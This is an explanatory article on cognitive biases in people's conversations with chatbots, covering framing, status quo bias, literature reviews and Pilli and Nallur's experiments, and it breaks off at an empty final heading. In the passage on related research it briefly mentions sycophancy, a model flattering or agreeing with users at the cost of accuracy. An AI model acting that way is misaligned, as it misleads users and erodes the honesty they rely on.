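# Cognitive biases in conversations with chatbots

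## What counts as a cognitive bias in a conversation with a machine

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated norm, such as logic, probability or consistency. Psychologists have studied these biases since the early 1970s, mostly by giving people short written problems. Many people now bring similar problems to a chatbot, such as which flight to book, how likely an illness is, or whether a news story is true. A chatbot, or conversational agent, is software that people use by exchanging written or spoken turns with it. A scripted agent draws its replies from text that a designer wrote in advance. An agent based on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text, generates a new reply each time. A spoken agent, such as Siri, uses speech and may run on a script or an LLM.

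Research on bias in these conversations takes its concepts and methods from earlier work in psychology. A long-running dispute in that work, over whether the supposed errors are errors at all, applies here too.

### Heuristics, norms and two kinds of thinking

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, proposed that people judge uncertain matters with a small number of heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard operation with an easy one. They compared this to how people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. The rule has some validity, because distant objects do look less sharp, but it leads people to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on very clear days. A bias is the error that follows from a heuristic, in a predictable direction. Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *BIASeD*, a proposal for AI systems that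 take account of human biases, use "heuristic" and "bias" interchangeably, which is convenient but obscures the fact that the same heuristic also produces many correct answers.

A bias differs from noise because it pushes errors in a consistent direction, so they do not balance out. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, explains in statistical terms that a random error may distort a result on one occasion but balances out on average.

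Nobody can call a judgement wrong without a norm, the standard of correct judgement against which to measure it. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments the norm was Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely it was that each described an engineer and not a lawyer. Half of them learned that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other half that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Bayes' rule gives

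odds of engineer after reading = odds of engineer in the pool × how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer.

Both halves read the same sketches, so the last factor cancels out and the odds should differ by a factor of (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.3/0.7), or about 5.44. But the two halves gave nearly the same answers. For a sketch of a man called Dick, which contained nothing relevant to his profession, both put the probability at 0.5, although the pool alone should have led one half to 0.7 and the other to 0.3. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) drew a weaker conclusion from two decades of follow-up work, that people generally underweight such background proportions but do not ignore them.

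The two-system account tries to explain why people let a shortcut stand. Kahneman (2003), in *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, described System 1 as fast, automatic and effortless, and System 2 as slow, effortful and able to follow rules. System 2 also checks System 1's answers, but laxly. Kahneman illustrates this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, but the correct answer is five cents. Half of a sample of Princeton students (47 of 93) and 56% of a sample at the University of Michigan (164 of 293) got it wrong. Mental load weakens the checking further, and people holding several digits in memory are more likely to blurt out whatever occurs to them.

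Defenders of the theory of fast and slow thinking have long rejected the idea that fast thinking is biased and slow thinking is correct. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, goes further and disputes the assumption that intuition cannot produce logically sound answers to the classic puzzles, for which he finds no solid evidence. A person's quick reply to a chatbot is therefore poor evidence of bias by itself.

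### The dispute over norms

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the early 1990s that many "biases" are sensible behaviour judged by the wrong standard. *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 1996) makes this case with the Linda problem, the best-known problem in the field. Participants read a description of Linda that suggests she is a feminist, then say whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second. In probability theory, the second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

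Gigerenzer replied that readers have to work out what the question means before they can answer it. In ordinary English "probable" can mean "plausible". Between 20% and 50% of participants also seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, and on that reading feminist bank tellers are not a subset of the first option. If the researcher asks instead how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, the share of people who break the rule falls from about 85% to 20% or less. Gigerenzer also complained that "representativeness", Tversky and Kahneman's name for judging by resemblance, was a label that could fit almost any result after the fact.

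Kahneman and Tversky replied that most of their norms did not depend on the contested idea that a single event has a probability. They had often compared people's estimates with measured quantities. They also pointed out that most participants would rather bet on Linda being a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is the worse bet on any reading of "probable". They then reran the frequency version with separate groups, so that each participant judged only one category. Asked about 1,000 women like Linda, one group gave a median estimate of 13 to 20 bank tellers, and another gave a median of "more than 50" feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer was not persuaded, because no single participant had contradicted themselves.

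The philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop argue in *Ending the Rationality Wars* (2002) that most of the dispute over human rationality is rhetoric. Gigerenzer himself teaches doctors to reason better by restating probabilities as counts, which he could not do if their original answers had no errors. In one of the philosophers' examples, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones and one sick one test positive, so a positive result means roughly a 2% chance of illness. Only 18% of a group of staff and students at Harvard Medical School came close to that figure, and 45% wrongly said 95%. When other researchers gave the problem to a different group in counts, 76% got it right, so the error depended on the wording.

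The objection loses most of its force when an outside fact settles the answer, as it does here. It keeps its force when the only norm is consistency between two descriptions of the same options. Gigerenzer (2024) argues in *The rationality wars* that the dispute is about what good reasoning is, and cites other psychologists who hold that speakers imply things by their choice of words and that listeners are right to pick up on them. Someone who reads a chatbot's warm description of one hotel and flat description of another may reasonably conclude that the chatbot recommends the first. If they then choose it, they are taking advice. An experimenter who wants to call that choice a bias has to show that the wording implied no such advice, or that the advice was bad.

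### Three senses of "bias"

People who write about chatbots use "bias" to mean at least three things. In *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?*, Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues (2025) review 127 papers on human-computer interaction. They define a bias as a systematic deviation from a norm and attribute the different meanings to writers choosing different norms.

| Sense | Norm | Invented example |
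|---|---|---|
| Cognitive bias | Logic, probability, consistency | A user changes their choice of ticket when the chatbot words the same facts differently |
| Social bias | Equal treatment or portrayal of groups of people | A chatbot suggests lower-paid jobs to women than to men with the same record |
| Statistical or algorithmic bias | The true value, or another standard for a system's output | A chatbot's estimates of journey times run ten minutes short on average |

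The last two often overlap. In *Beyond Isolation*, von Felten (2025) gives the example of heart disease, which doctors have historically underdiagnosed in women. A model trained on their records will make more accurate predictions for men, which is both a statistical error and unequal treatment. Social bias in a model can also make people's judgements more biased. Von Felten reports an experiment in which a generative AI system over-represented white men as financial managers, and its users then made more biased judgements. Still, the different senses of bias need different evidence and remedies. Gulati and colleagues complain that failing to distinguish human cognitive bias from algorithmic bias has already led to misrepresentations.

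### Whose bias

Even when "bias" means cognitive bias, a paper on "bias in chatbots" may be about the chatbot's user, the person who rates it, or its underlying model.

*Exploring Conversational Agents as an Effective Tool for Measuring Cognitive Biases* (Pilli, 2024) looked for the framing effect in users, meaning a change of choice caused by describing the same options differently. A trip-planning chatbot asked people to choose between Brussels and Malaga and told them that the trip to Brussels would cause higher carbon emissions. For one group it added that Brussels "offers spectacular natural views" and gave only a surface area for Malaga. The comparison group read the surface areas of both. Pilli counted a preference for the higher-emission city as a sign of the framing effect. Across the whole conversation the groups differed reliably, though the framing effect was small (an effect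 size of 0.109). The Gigerenzer objection applies with some force here, because "spectacular natural views" is extra information about Brussels, and a traveller who cares more about scenery than about emissions has made no mistake in choosing it.

A rater's bias would distort what researchers and developers believe about a chatbot. Gulati and colleagues ask whether the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves judgments of others, occurs with chatbots. If it does, a rater who likes a chatbot's friendly tone might rate its medical answers as more accurate than the same answers from a curt one.

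Von Felten asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4-turbo, two mirrored questions. When the prompt said that the political right was destroying democracy and asked ChatGPT to agree, it named specific charges, such as restrictions on voting rights, before adding the opposing view. When asked the same question about the left, it asked what the user was worried about and named no charges. Von Felten treats this as political bias in the system. It could also be treated as a failure of consistency, the kind of norm cognitive psychologists use. Either way, one reply to each question proves little, because an LLM can answer the same question differently another time.

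### Measuring a bias with two groups

The basic method gives each of two randomly assigned groups a different version of the same problem and compares their choices. In an invented example, a chatbot offers 200 people a choice between a cheap train and an expensive one. It tells 100 of them that the cheap train arrives on time on 90 days in 100, and the other 100 that it arrives late on 10 days in 100. Everything else is identical.

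| What the chatbot wrote | People | Chose the cheap train |
|---|---|---|
| "On time on 90 days in 100" | 100 | 70 |
| "Late on 10 days in 100" | 100 | 48 |

Both sentences state the same fact, so by the norm of consistency the two groups should choose alike. The measured bias is the difference, 70% − 48% = 22 percentage points. Random assignment spreads thrifty and impatient people evenly over the groups, apart from chance differences. The standard error estimates how much these contribute, and here it is √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.48 × 0.52/100), or about 7 points. A gap of 22 is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten people in each group, and 7 choices against 5, the gap would be 20 points but the standard error would be 21, so chance could easily produce such a gap.

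No single answer in the table shows a bias. A woman who read "on time" and took the cheap train may be short of money. Nearly half of the other group took it too, and we would need her answer to the other wording to know whether the wording affected her choice. Kahneman and Tversky concede that in such a design nobody can say which participant erred. They compare it to a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better than another even though no patient has taken both. The 22-point gap is also a net figure, so if the wording pushed some people the opposite way, it changed more choices than the gap suggests.

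Experimenters don't show everyone both versions because people then notice what the experimenter is after and can correct themselves. When Kahneman and Tversky had a third group estimate the numbers of bank tellers and feminist bank tellers side by side, 64% followed the rule that the second number can't exceed the first. Problems with one right answer, like the bat and ball, are a partial exception because a single reply can be wrong, though it might still be a slip. The evidence for a bias is that so many people make the same mistake.

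### What a conversation adds

Gulati and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the known biases appear when people deal with AI systems, or how strongly. A conversation differs from a questionnaire in several ways that could matter.

A conversation with a chatbot has earlier turns, which Pilli sees mainly as an advantage for measurement. With a one-off task, a researcher can mistake a random error for a systematic one, whereas Pilli's chatbot could pose several choices in a ten-turn dialogue, and the statistical evidence for a bias grew stronger as the dialogue went on. More answers per person would also strengthen the evidence from a paper questionnaire, so this advantage is not specific to chatbots. The drawback is that the turns are not independent, because a price or an opinion from the start of the chat is still on the screen, or in the user's mind, when the next choice arrives.

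The conversation partner may also adapt to the user. A questionnaire's questions stay the same whatever the respondent answers, while an LLM-based agent responds to the user's own words, including any assumption built into them. Von Felten worries that the two sides then reinforce each other over successive messages. Adaptation also weakens the two-group method, which depends on everyone in a group receiving the same version. A scripted agent can guarantee this, but when an LLM composes each reply, two people in the same group may read noticeably different descriptions of the same train. The experimenter therefore has to set the wording of the critical sentences in advance or check the transcripts afterwards.

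According to Kahneman, people automatically register how easily a thought or perception comes to them. An LLM's prose reads smoothly whether its content is right or wrong, so a user who takes ease of reading as a sign of truth has little to warn them of errors.

Someone who hears a chatbot read out three hotels, with no text to look back at, has to remember the prices while choosing. This resembles the task of holding digits in mind, so on Kahneman's account we would expect listeners to check their first answers less often than readers do. An experimenter could test this by giving one group the options in speech and another the same options in writing.

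## How much has been studied, and which biases

Few experiments have tested chatbot users for a named cognitive bias, though the number found depends on who counts and which words they search for. Two literature reviews give counts, and two researchers who have run several such experiments provide a list.

### A rapid review of bias in chatbots

*Revisão Rápida sobre Vieses em Chatbots*, by Ribeiro, Siqueira and de Bayser, mapped the biases that researchers had reported in chatbots of any kind. It is a rapid review, a systematic review shortened to save time. Rapid reviews usually search one database, rely on one researcher and don't grade the quality of the studies.

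Ribeiro and colleagues began with a focus group of six technology specialists, who talked for about an hour about ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The specialists worried that users would accept answers because the chatbot gave them with "conviction", and because many users know too little about a subject to question what they read. Ribeiro and colleagues identified two biases in these remarks, which gave them something to look for in their review. These were confirmation bias, which means seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, and anchoring, the pull of a first value or example on a later estimate. Confirmation bias is an odd fit, since a user who knows nothing about a subject has little belief to confirm. Automation bias, using an automated system's output in place of one's own checking, would be closer.

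The reviewers searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, in June and October 2023. A record had to contain "bias" or "unfairness". It also had to contain "ChatGPT", "chatbot", "LLM" or "large language model", or else "conversational" together with a word such as "bot", "tool" or "agent". The reviewers used "bias" rather than "cognitive bias" because they wanted a broad range of work.

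The search returned 488 records, many of them off topic. The reviewers cut these to 35 by reading titles, to 27 by reading abstracts and keywords, and to 18 by reading the full papers. In those 18 papers they found seven kinds of bias. They classed five as social (gender, political, racial, religious and anti-LGBTQ+ bias) and only two, anchoring and egocentric bias, as cognitive.

Four of the 18 papers deal with cognitive bias. Santhanam and colleagues (2020) studied anchoring in people who rated the output of conversational agents. Hayashi and colleagues (2012) studied egocentric bias in people who worked in a group with several virtual agents. Pfeuffer and colleagues (2019) studied egocentric bias and gender stereotypes in people who took advice from an agent. Bouchet and Sansonnet (2009) modelled subjectivity and cognitive biases, aiming to build a more realistic and efficient assisting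 agent. Ribeiro and colleagues do not place this design work under any of their seven kinds of bias, and they report no result from it.

The evidence therefore comes from three papers, and the two on egocentric bias cover different phenomena. Ribeiro and colleagues define the bias as a failure to allow for what a partner can and cannot refer to, which suits a group task. In research on advice, the term means giving another's advice less weight than one's own first estimate, beyond what accuracy warrants. Each of the three phenomena was tested in only one study. Because people in the anchoring study rated output rather than interacting with an agent, only two of the 18 papers tested a cognitive bias during interaction.

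The four papers on cognitive bias appeared between 2009 and 2020, before the release of ChatGPT, while the other 14 appeared between 2021 and 2023. So the search found no study of cognitive bias in users of the kind of chatbot the specialists had been discussing. It found no study of confirmation bias at all. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that conversation brings up social questions, and with them social biases. Convenience may explain as much of the focus on social bias, because a researcher can test a model for prejudice by sending it prompts but needs participants to test users for confirmation bias.

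### A review of human-computer interaction

Boonprakong and colleagues reviewed research on cognitive bias across the whole field of human-computer interaction. They searched the full text of papers published between January 2010 and May 2024, mostly in the field's leading outlets, for "cognitive bias", "human bias", "decision bias" or "confirmation bias". They found 483 records and kept 234 after screening titles and abstracts. They then dropped 92 papers that did not have cognitive bias as a main focus or variable, 14 short papers and one that was not in English, which left 127.

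After merging synonyms, they counted 92 distinct biases. Confirmation bias appeared in the most papers, 45, partly because it was one of the search terms. Anchoring appeared in 21, the framing effect in 14, and availability bias (judging by how easily examples come to mind) in 8. No other named bias appeared in more than five papers, and 20 papers used the term "cognitive bias" without specifying which. Much of the work is recent, with 60 of the 127 papers dating from 2022 or later.

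Boonprakong and colleagues sorted the papers into eight areas of application:

| Area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Information interaction and recommender systems | 30 |
| Human-AI interaction | 26 |
| Visualisation | 22 |
| Behaviour change | 16 |
| Usability | 11 |
| Cooperative work and social computing | 11 |
| Human-robot interaction and autonomous systems | 7 |
| Games | 4 |

Conversational agents have no area of their own, so studies that involve them are hard to spot. Two such studies are listed under information interaction, and neither has the word "bias" in its title. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) studied how search systems powered by LLMs affect the diversity of the information people look for, and Aicher and colleagues (2023) modelled "self-imposed filter bubbles" in argumentative dialogues.

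None of the rapid review's four papers on cognitive bias is among this report's references. Bouchet and Sansonnet published too early for the review to include them. The other references fall within the review's dates, so its choice of outlets and search terms must have excluded them.

### The studies that specialists count

Stephen Pilli, whose trip-planning chatbot tested for the framing effect, has since worked with Vivek Nallur on how people choose when a chatbot presents the options. Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, describe six earlier studies of cognitive biases and conversational agents. One is Pilli's own. The others are:

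- Ali Mehenni and colleagues tested whether a conversational agent, a robot or a person could sway how generously children shared in a game.
- Dubiel and colleagues varied the quality of a synthetic voice and looked for changes in listeners' choices.
- Kalashnikova and colleagues compared how well chatbots, robots and people could shift opinions on ecological behaviour through wording.
- Yamamoto had a chatbot end its replies on a hint, to exploit the urge to finish an interrupted task.
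- Ji and colleagues proposed a way to study anchoring and confirmation bias in spoken search. Their work is largely theoretical.

Pilli and Nallur list the same six studies in both of their 2026 papers, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* and *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*. In the second, they criticize all six. They call the design of Pilli's earlier study preliminary or underdeveloped, and say that Ali Mehenni, Kalashnikova and Yamamoto studied less popular biases and that Dubiel and Ji used only one modality.

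Some of the six also show influence without clearly showing a bias. According to Pilli and Nallur, the children responded more to the artificial partners than to people, which points to a bias towards authority. But influence is a bias only if it departs from some norm, and it is hard to say how far a child should follow a robot's suggestion about sharing. Nor is it a bias when a chatbot changes someone's opinion about the environment, unless the new opinion is worse founded than the old one.

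Pilli and Nallur's own experiments were large for this field, with 756, 1,648 and 1,100 participants. They provide less independent evidence than those numbers suggest, because all three papers use the same three scenarios to test for status quo bias, the tendency to choose an option more often when it is presented as the current state.

No study of cognitive bias in conversation appears on more than one of the three lists: the rapid review, the review of human-computer interaction and the specialists' list of six. Differences in dates and scope partly explain this. Pilli's 2024 study, for example, came too late for the rapid review. But if any of the lists had captured most of the relevant work, we would expect some overlap. The studies are scattered, and there are probably more of them than any of the lists suggests.

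Later publications have not settled the count. *Human Factors in AI Chatbot Use* (Lutz, Matos and Silva-Calpa, 2026) reviews research on user experience and human factors, a much broader subject. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025) still calls that bias "relatively underexamined" in this setting, and discusses it conceptually, without an experiment. *GenAI Improves Decision-Making* (Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference on information systems, reports what it calls the first empirical evidence that ChatGPT can reduce its users' biases. If that is correct, research on chatbots as a remedy started very late.

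### Is the literature really thin?

The rapid review's count was too low for several reasons. It used one database, and it ended less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Its search string had no separate term for voice assistants or robots. Most importantly, the reviewers discarded 453 of the 488 records (93%) based on the title alone. Ribeiro and colleagues list the single database and the screening as threats to validity.

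The review of human-computer interaction gives a rough idea of how much a narrow search can miss. When Boonprakong and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts in the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, they got 31 results. Their full-text search took 381 records from the same library. Many of those were irrelevant. If they survived screening at the same rate as the whole set, 127 in 483, then

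relevant papers in the library ≈ 381 × 127/483 ≈ 100,

and the narrow search would have found fewer than a third of them even if all 31 results were relevant. Scaling up the rapid review's four papers by the same factor gives about 13. The two searches differ in too many ways for this to be more than an order of magnitude, but a dozen or so papers would still be a small literature. For comparison, *Psychological insights into the research and practice of embodied conversational agents* (2023), a meta-review that also covers chatbots and social robots, includes 315 articles. Psychologists have clearly studied conversational agents. They have mostly asked about other things, such as whether the agents help people with mental disorders or dementia.

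A bigger correction comes from counting related research that goes by other names. Trust researchers study when people believe a chatbot they should doubt, which is close to studying automation bias. Pareek and colleagues (2026), for example, proposed a workshop on how users can learn to trust AI when appropriate and distrust it when necessary, citing the fluent and seemingly confident replies of conversational agents as motivation. Research on persuasion and nudging overlaps in part with research on framing. Work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate, bears on confirmation bias. Lutz and colleagues point out that customer service researchers tend to take a commercial view and ask how to win users' trust. Studying bias instead requires asking whether that trust is deserved.

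Counting all of this work would overstate how much these biases have been studied. Over-reliance, for example, means following a system's advice when it is wrong. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong figure for a tax allowance and they enter it on their form, they may have deferred to it because it was a machine, or started from its figure and adjusted too little. They may also have had no way to check, in which case trusting a usually reliable source was reasonable. A study that records only that people copied the wrong figure does not show which of these happened, so it is good evidence of over-reliance but weak evidence for any particular bias.

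Lists that only name biases can also inflate the count. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a review of ChatGPT by Ray (2023) that lists 23 kinds of bias, including anchoring, availability, hindsight and confirmation bias, but does not discuss their effects.

Few experiments have measured a named cognitive bias in chatbot users against a stated norm. Much more research has examined whether chatbots can mislead people or whether people trust them too much.

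A separate and growing body of research studies biases in the models themselves, which doesn't require human participants. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) covers nine biases in eight models. *CogBias* (2026) sorts the biases of language models into 11 categories, one of which has no direct human counterpart. Such tests examine a chatbot's answers, not the reader's judgement.

### What stays thin after the correction

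Replications of chatbot experiments are scarce, and none of the three lists describes one by a second team. Pilli and Nallur took their status quo scenarios from a classic questionnaire study by Samuelson and Zeckhauser, which Xiao and colleagues successfully repeated as a web survey in 2021. The finding therefore has good support from paper questionnaires and web surveys, but its support in chatbots comes from one research group.

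Studies of real conversations are even rarer. Boonprakong and colleagues note that most of the studies they reviewed took place in controlled settings. In Pilli and Nallur's experiments, the chatbot followed a fixed structure and posed hypothetical problems, such as how to divide a national budget for road safety. The fixed structure keeps the wording constant, but few people have to make such decisions, and participants lose nothing by choosing badly. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own mortgage has a reason to check the answer and can ask follow-up questions that change how the options look.

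We know even less about long-term use. Lutz and colleagues identify the long-term impact of chatbots as a gap in the research they reviewed. A single session cannot show whether people learn to discount a chatbot's wording after a few bad recommendations, or check its answers less as they get used to it. Tests on models have a similar limit, and *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* leaves open whether the effects it reports build up or reverse over a longer dialogue.

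The reviews, like the experiments, leave a gap in language coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote their review in Portuguese but used only English search terms. Boonprakong and colleagues excluded only one paper for its language, but they searched mainly outlets that publish in English. Neither review reports which language the participants and chatbots used. This gap matters most for framing effects, which depend on exact wording, because two phrases that are equivalent in English may not be equivalent in translation.

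The table gives a rough count of the studies on each bias discussed in the following sections. The count does not measure how large or reliable the effects are.

| Bias | Typical measure | Amount of evidence in chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | Difference in choices between two descriptions of the same options | Small: Pilli's study and one paper by Pilli and Nallur |
| Status quo bias | How much more often people choose an option when it is the current state | Small: three papers by Pilli and Nallur that share their scenarios |
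| Anchoring | Shift of estimates or ratings towards a first value or example | Very small: one study of people rating chatbot output, and more on other AI systems |
| Egocentric bias | Failure to allow for a partner's perspective, or too little weight on advice | Very small: one study for each meaning |
| Confirmation bias | Share of questions asked or sources read that favour the user's existing view | Small: none in the rapid review, some under information seeking |
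| Automation bias | How often people follow a wrong answer or miss an error | Moderate, mostly under trust and reliance, with much more on other AI systems |
| Anthropomorphism (ascribing human traits to something that is not human) | Ratings of how human the agent seems | Large, but seldom as a study of bias |
| Biases ascribed to the model | Change in a model's answers between versions of a prompt | Large and growing, with little on long dialogues |

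## Framing and status quo bias in choices offered by a chatbot

When a chatbot offers someone two options, the way it words them can produce a framing effect. Labeling the option the person already has as "current" can also produce status quo bias. Psychologists distinguish three kinds of framing, and they often explain both framing effects and status quo bias by loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

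### The effects on one example

Suppose a chatbot helps a household choose between a fixed and a variable electricity tariff, and the choice affects a £200 rebate.

| Effect | What it means | In the tariff chat |
|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice framing | People choose differently between a sure outcome and a gamble when the wording presents the same outcomes as gains or as losses | "Fixed: you keep £100 of the rebate. Variable: an even chance of keeping all of it or none" against "Fixed: you lose £100 of the rebate. Variable: an even chance of losing none of it or all" |
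| Attribute framing | People judge an option differently when one of its features has a positive or a negative description | "80% of the power is renewable" against "20% of the power is not renewable" |
| Goal framing | People are more or less willing to act when the wording stresses the benefit of acting or the cost of not acting | "If you switch, you save £60 a year" against "If you don't switch, you miss out on £60 a year" |
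| Loss aversion | A loss weighs more than an equal gain | The household refuses an even chance of paying £100 more or £110 less |
| Status quo bias | People choose an option more often because it is the current one | The household picks the fixed tariff more often when the chatbot adds "this is your tariff now" |

Unlike the other four, loss aversion is a proposed cause of status quo bias. Anyone who leaves a tariff gives up its good features and gains those of another, so if losses weigh more than gains, staying looks better. But Pilli and Nallur list other possible causes of status quo bias, including inertia and the wish to avoid effort or regret. An experiment in which people stick with their current option therefore doesn't show that they are loss averse.

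### The college job problem as a chat

In one problem from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's classic questionnaire, people choose between two teaching jobs. Pilli and Nallur had a chatbot pose it. After some unrelated questions, the bot sent a message with a situation and two options, and the participant replied with a choice. College A was on the east coast and very prestigious, with a fair chance of tenure (a permanent post). College B was on the west coast and had low prestige but a good chance of tenure. Both paid a high salary. Only the situation and the labels changed:

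| Version | Situation | Options, in the order shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | You have just finished your graduate degree and have two offers | College A; College B |
| A is current | You are an assistant professor at College A and hear of a job elsewhere | Remain at College A; Move to College B |
| B is current | You are an assistant professor at College B and hear of a job elsewhere | Remain at College B; Move to College A |

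Someone who cares most about prestige should choose College A in every version, and someone who cares most about tenure should choose College B. Status quo bias makes a job most popular when it is the current one, less popular when neither job is current, and least popular when the other job is current.

This norm is debatable. A professor who leaves College A has to move across the country, away from friends and colleagues and perhaps from a partner's job. The problem doesn't mention these drawbacks, but a sensible reader might consider them. The bot also listed the current job first, so College B moved from second place to first when it became the current job. A habit of picking the first option would look like status quo bias in that version.

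The other two status quo tasks involve less upheaval. In one, a national commission divides its road safety budget between safer cars and safer highways, either 60/40 or 50/50, and either split may be the current one. In the other, an investor chooses between a moderate-risk and a high-risk company and may have inherited a portfolio already invested in one of them. Even so, a participant could reasonably assume that whoever set the current budget had a reason for it.

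### From a pilot to 1,648 people

Pilli's trip-planning chatbot was a pilot for this work. Pilli recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and split them evenly between the two versions of the chat. Pilli reported a small effect for framing and a somewhat larger one, 0.205, for loss aversion. The meaning of the second figure is unclear because the paper includes the framing message and its neutral counterpart but no example of a loss-aversion message.

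Pilli and Nallur then replaced trip planning with established problems. In their 2025 study, they gave 756 people the three status quo tasks after either an easy or a demanding chat. After the easy chat, results on two of the three tasks were consistent with earlier studies. The demanding chat moved the effects in the predicted direction, but the bias was significant in only one case.

The largest experiment added three framing tasks and had 1,648 participants. Pilli and Nallur registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and paid them $8 an hour. Each person did only one of the six tasks, in one version and after one kind of chat, although Pilli and Nallur write in the abstract that participants completed six. The experiment is therefore closer to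 six separate experiments with 176 to 396 people each.

The paper with 1,100 participants reports the status quo part of the larger experiment, with the same preregistration and dataset, so this total already includes its participants. The other 548 people in the experiment did the framing tasks.

Pilli and Nallur used the chat before the choice to vary cognitive load, the mental effort that a task or dialogue demands. In the simple version, the bot asked yes-or-no questions such as whether the participant liked pop music. In the complex version, it described a series of artists in terms of one another:

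- The first artist performs three shows, earns 2,000 units per show and has four stars.
- The second performs twice as many shows for the same pay and has the same rating.
- The third performs as many shows as the second, earns half the first artist's pay and has the first artist's rating.
- The fourth performs as many shows as the second, earns the same as the third and has two stars fewer than the first.

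After each new artist, participants said which one they preferred and why. The bot then told them to remember the details of the fourth artist (six shows, 1,000 units, two stars) because it would ask about them later. They had to keep these numbers in mind while answering the choice problem, which was about an unrelated subject.

Participants found the complex chat harder. On the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, average mental demand rose from 1.97 to 3.28 in the status quo part of the experiment, and effort rose from 2.00 to 2.98. Participants also took longer to respond. But they filled in the questionnaire after making their choice, and Pilli and Nallur acknowledge that a complex chat may also cause boredom, fatigue or distraction.

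### What the six tasks showed

Pilli and Nallur report each effect as Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two proportions:

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂)

By convention, an h of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If half of one group chooses an option, an h of 0.2 means that about 60% of the other group does, and an h of 0.73 means about 83%. The p-values in brackets are the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the wording made no difference.

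| Task | Earlier study | After the simple chat | After the complex chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-choice framing | 0.19 | 0.21 (0.39) | 0.73 (0.001) |
| Attribute framing | 0.27 | 0.29 (0.16) | 0.14 (0.55) |
| Goal framing | 0.68 | 0.23 (0.39) | 0.57 (0.014) |
| Status quo: budget | 0.78 | 0.78 (below 0.001) | 0.79 (below 0.001) |
| Status quo: investment | 0.38 | 0.08 (0.67) | 0.04 (1.00) |
| Status quo: college jobs | 1.26 | 0.46 (0.014) | 0.58 (0.002) |

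The status quo effect in the budget task is the most convincing result because it is large, matches the original study, and barely changed with the preceding chat. None of the framing effects was significant after the simple chat alone. Averaged over the two chats, h is about 0.47 for risky-choice framing and about 0.40 for goal framing. Both are more than two and a half standard errors from zero, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

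Whether a result is a framing effect in the strict sense depends on the wording of the task. The risky-choice task comes closest. An accident has trapped 100 people in a tunnel, and a transport officer must choose a plan. Under Plan A, 25 people "will be saved" in one version and 75 "will die" in the other. Plan B offers a 1/4 chance of saving everyone and a 3/4 chance of saving no one. The two versions describe the same outcomes, and both plans save 25 people on average (for Plan B, 1/4 × 100 = 25). Gigerenzer's kind of objection still partly applies, because "25 people will be saved" does not state what happens to the others. A reader who takes it to mean "at least 25" has a good reason to prefer Plan A in that version only.

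The other two framing tasks change what people know. In the attribute task, participants chose between two restaurants, and the bot gave the distance by bus in either miles or minutes. These descriptions are equivalent only to someone who knows how fast the bus goes. In the goal task, participants chose between public transport and a car for a 10-mile trip, and one group also read about environmental sustainability. Participants in that group who chose public transport may have done so because they learned or remembered something relevant. The goal task also doesn't contrast the benefits of acting with the costs of not acting, as the table of definitions does, so the "goal framing" result is better evidence that a chatbot can persuade people than that it can exploit a bias.

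For the status quo results, the published effect sizes do not match the published choice rates. Pilli and Nallur report that after the simple chat, 70% of participants chose College A when it was their current job, 55% in the neutral version and 53% when College B was their current job. The status quo effect for College A should compare 70% with 53%, which gives an h of 0.35. The paper reports 0.47, which matches a comparison of the 70% who stayed at College A with the 47% who stayed at College B. The same mismatch occurs in all three tasks and after both kinds of chat.

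The mismatch between the published choice rates and the reported effects matters most for the investment task. According to the published rates, 74% of participants chose the moderate-risk company when it was the current option and 22% chose it when the high-risk company was, which would be the largest status quo effect in the experiment. Pilli and Nallur, however, report no effect and write that choices stayed about the same. The most likely explanation is that the table swaps the two options in one condition of each task. Swapping them back reproduces all six effect sizes, and the share choosing the moderate-risk company becomes nearly constant across conditions, at 74%, 73% and 78%. The budget result holds whether or not the published rates are right. The college result also keeps the same direction, but the effect is weaker if the published rates are right.

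### Does mental load strengthen the biases?

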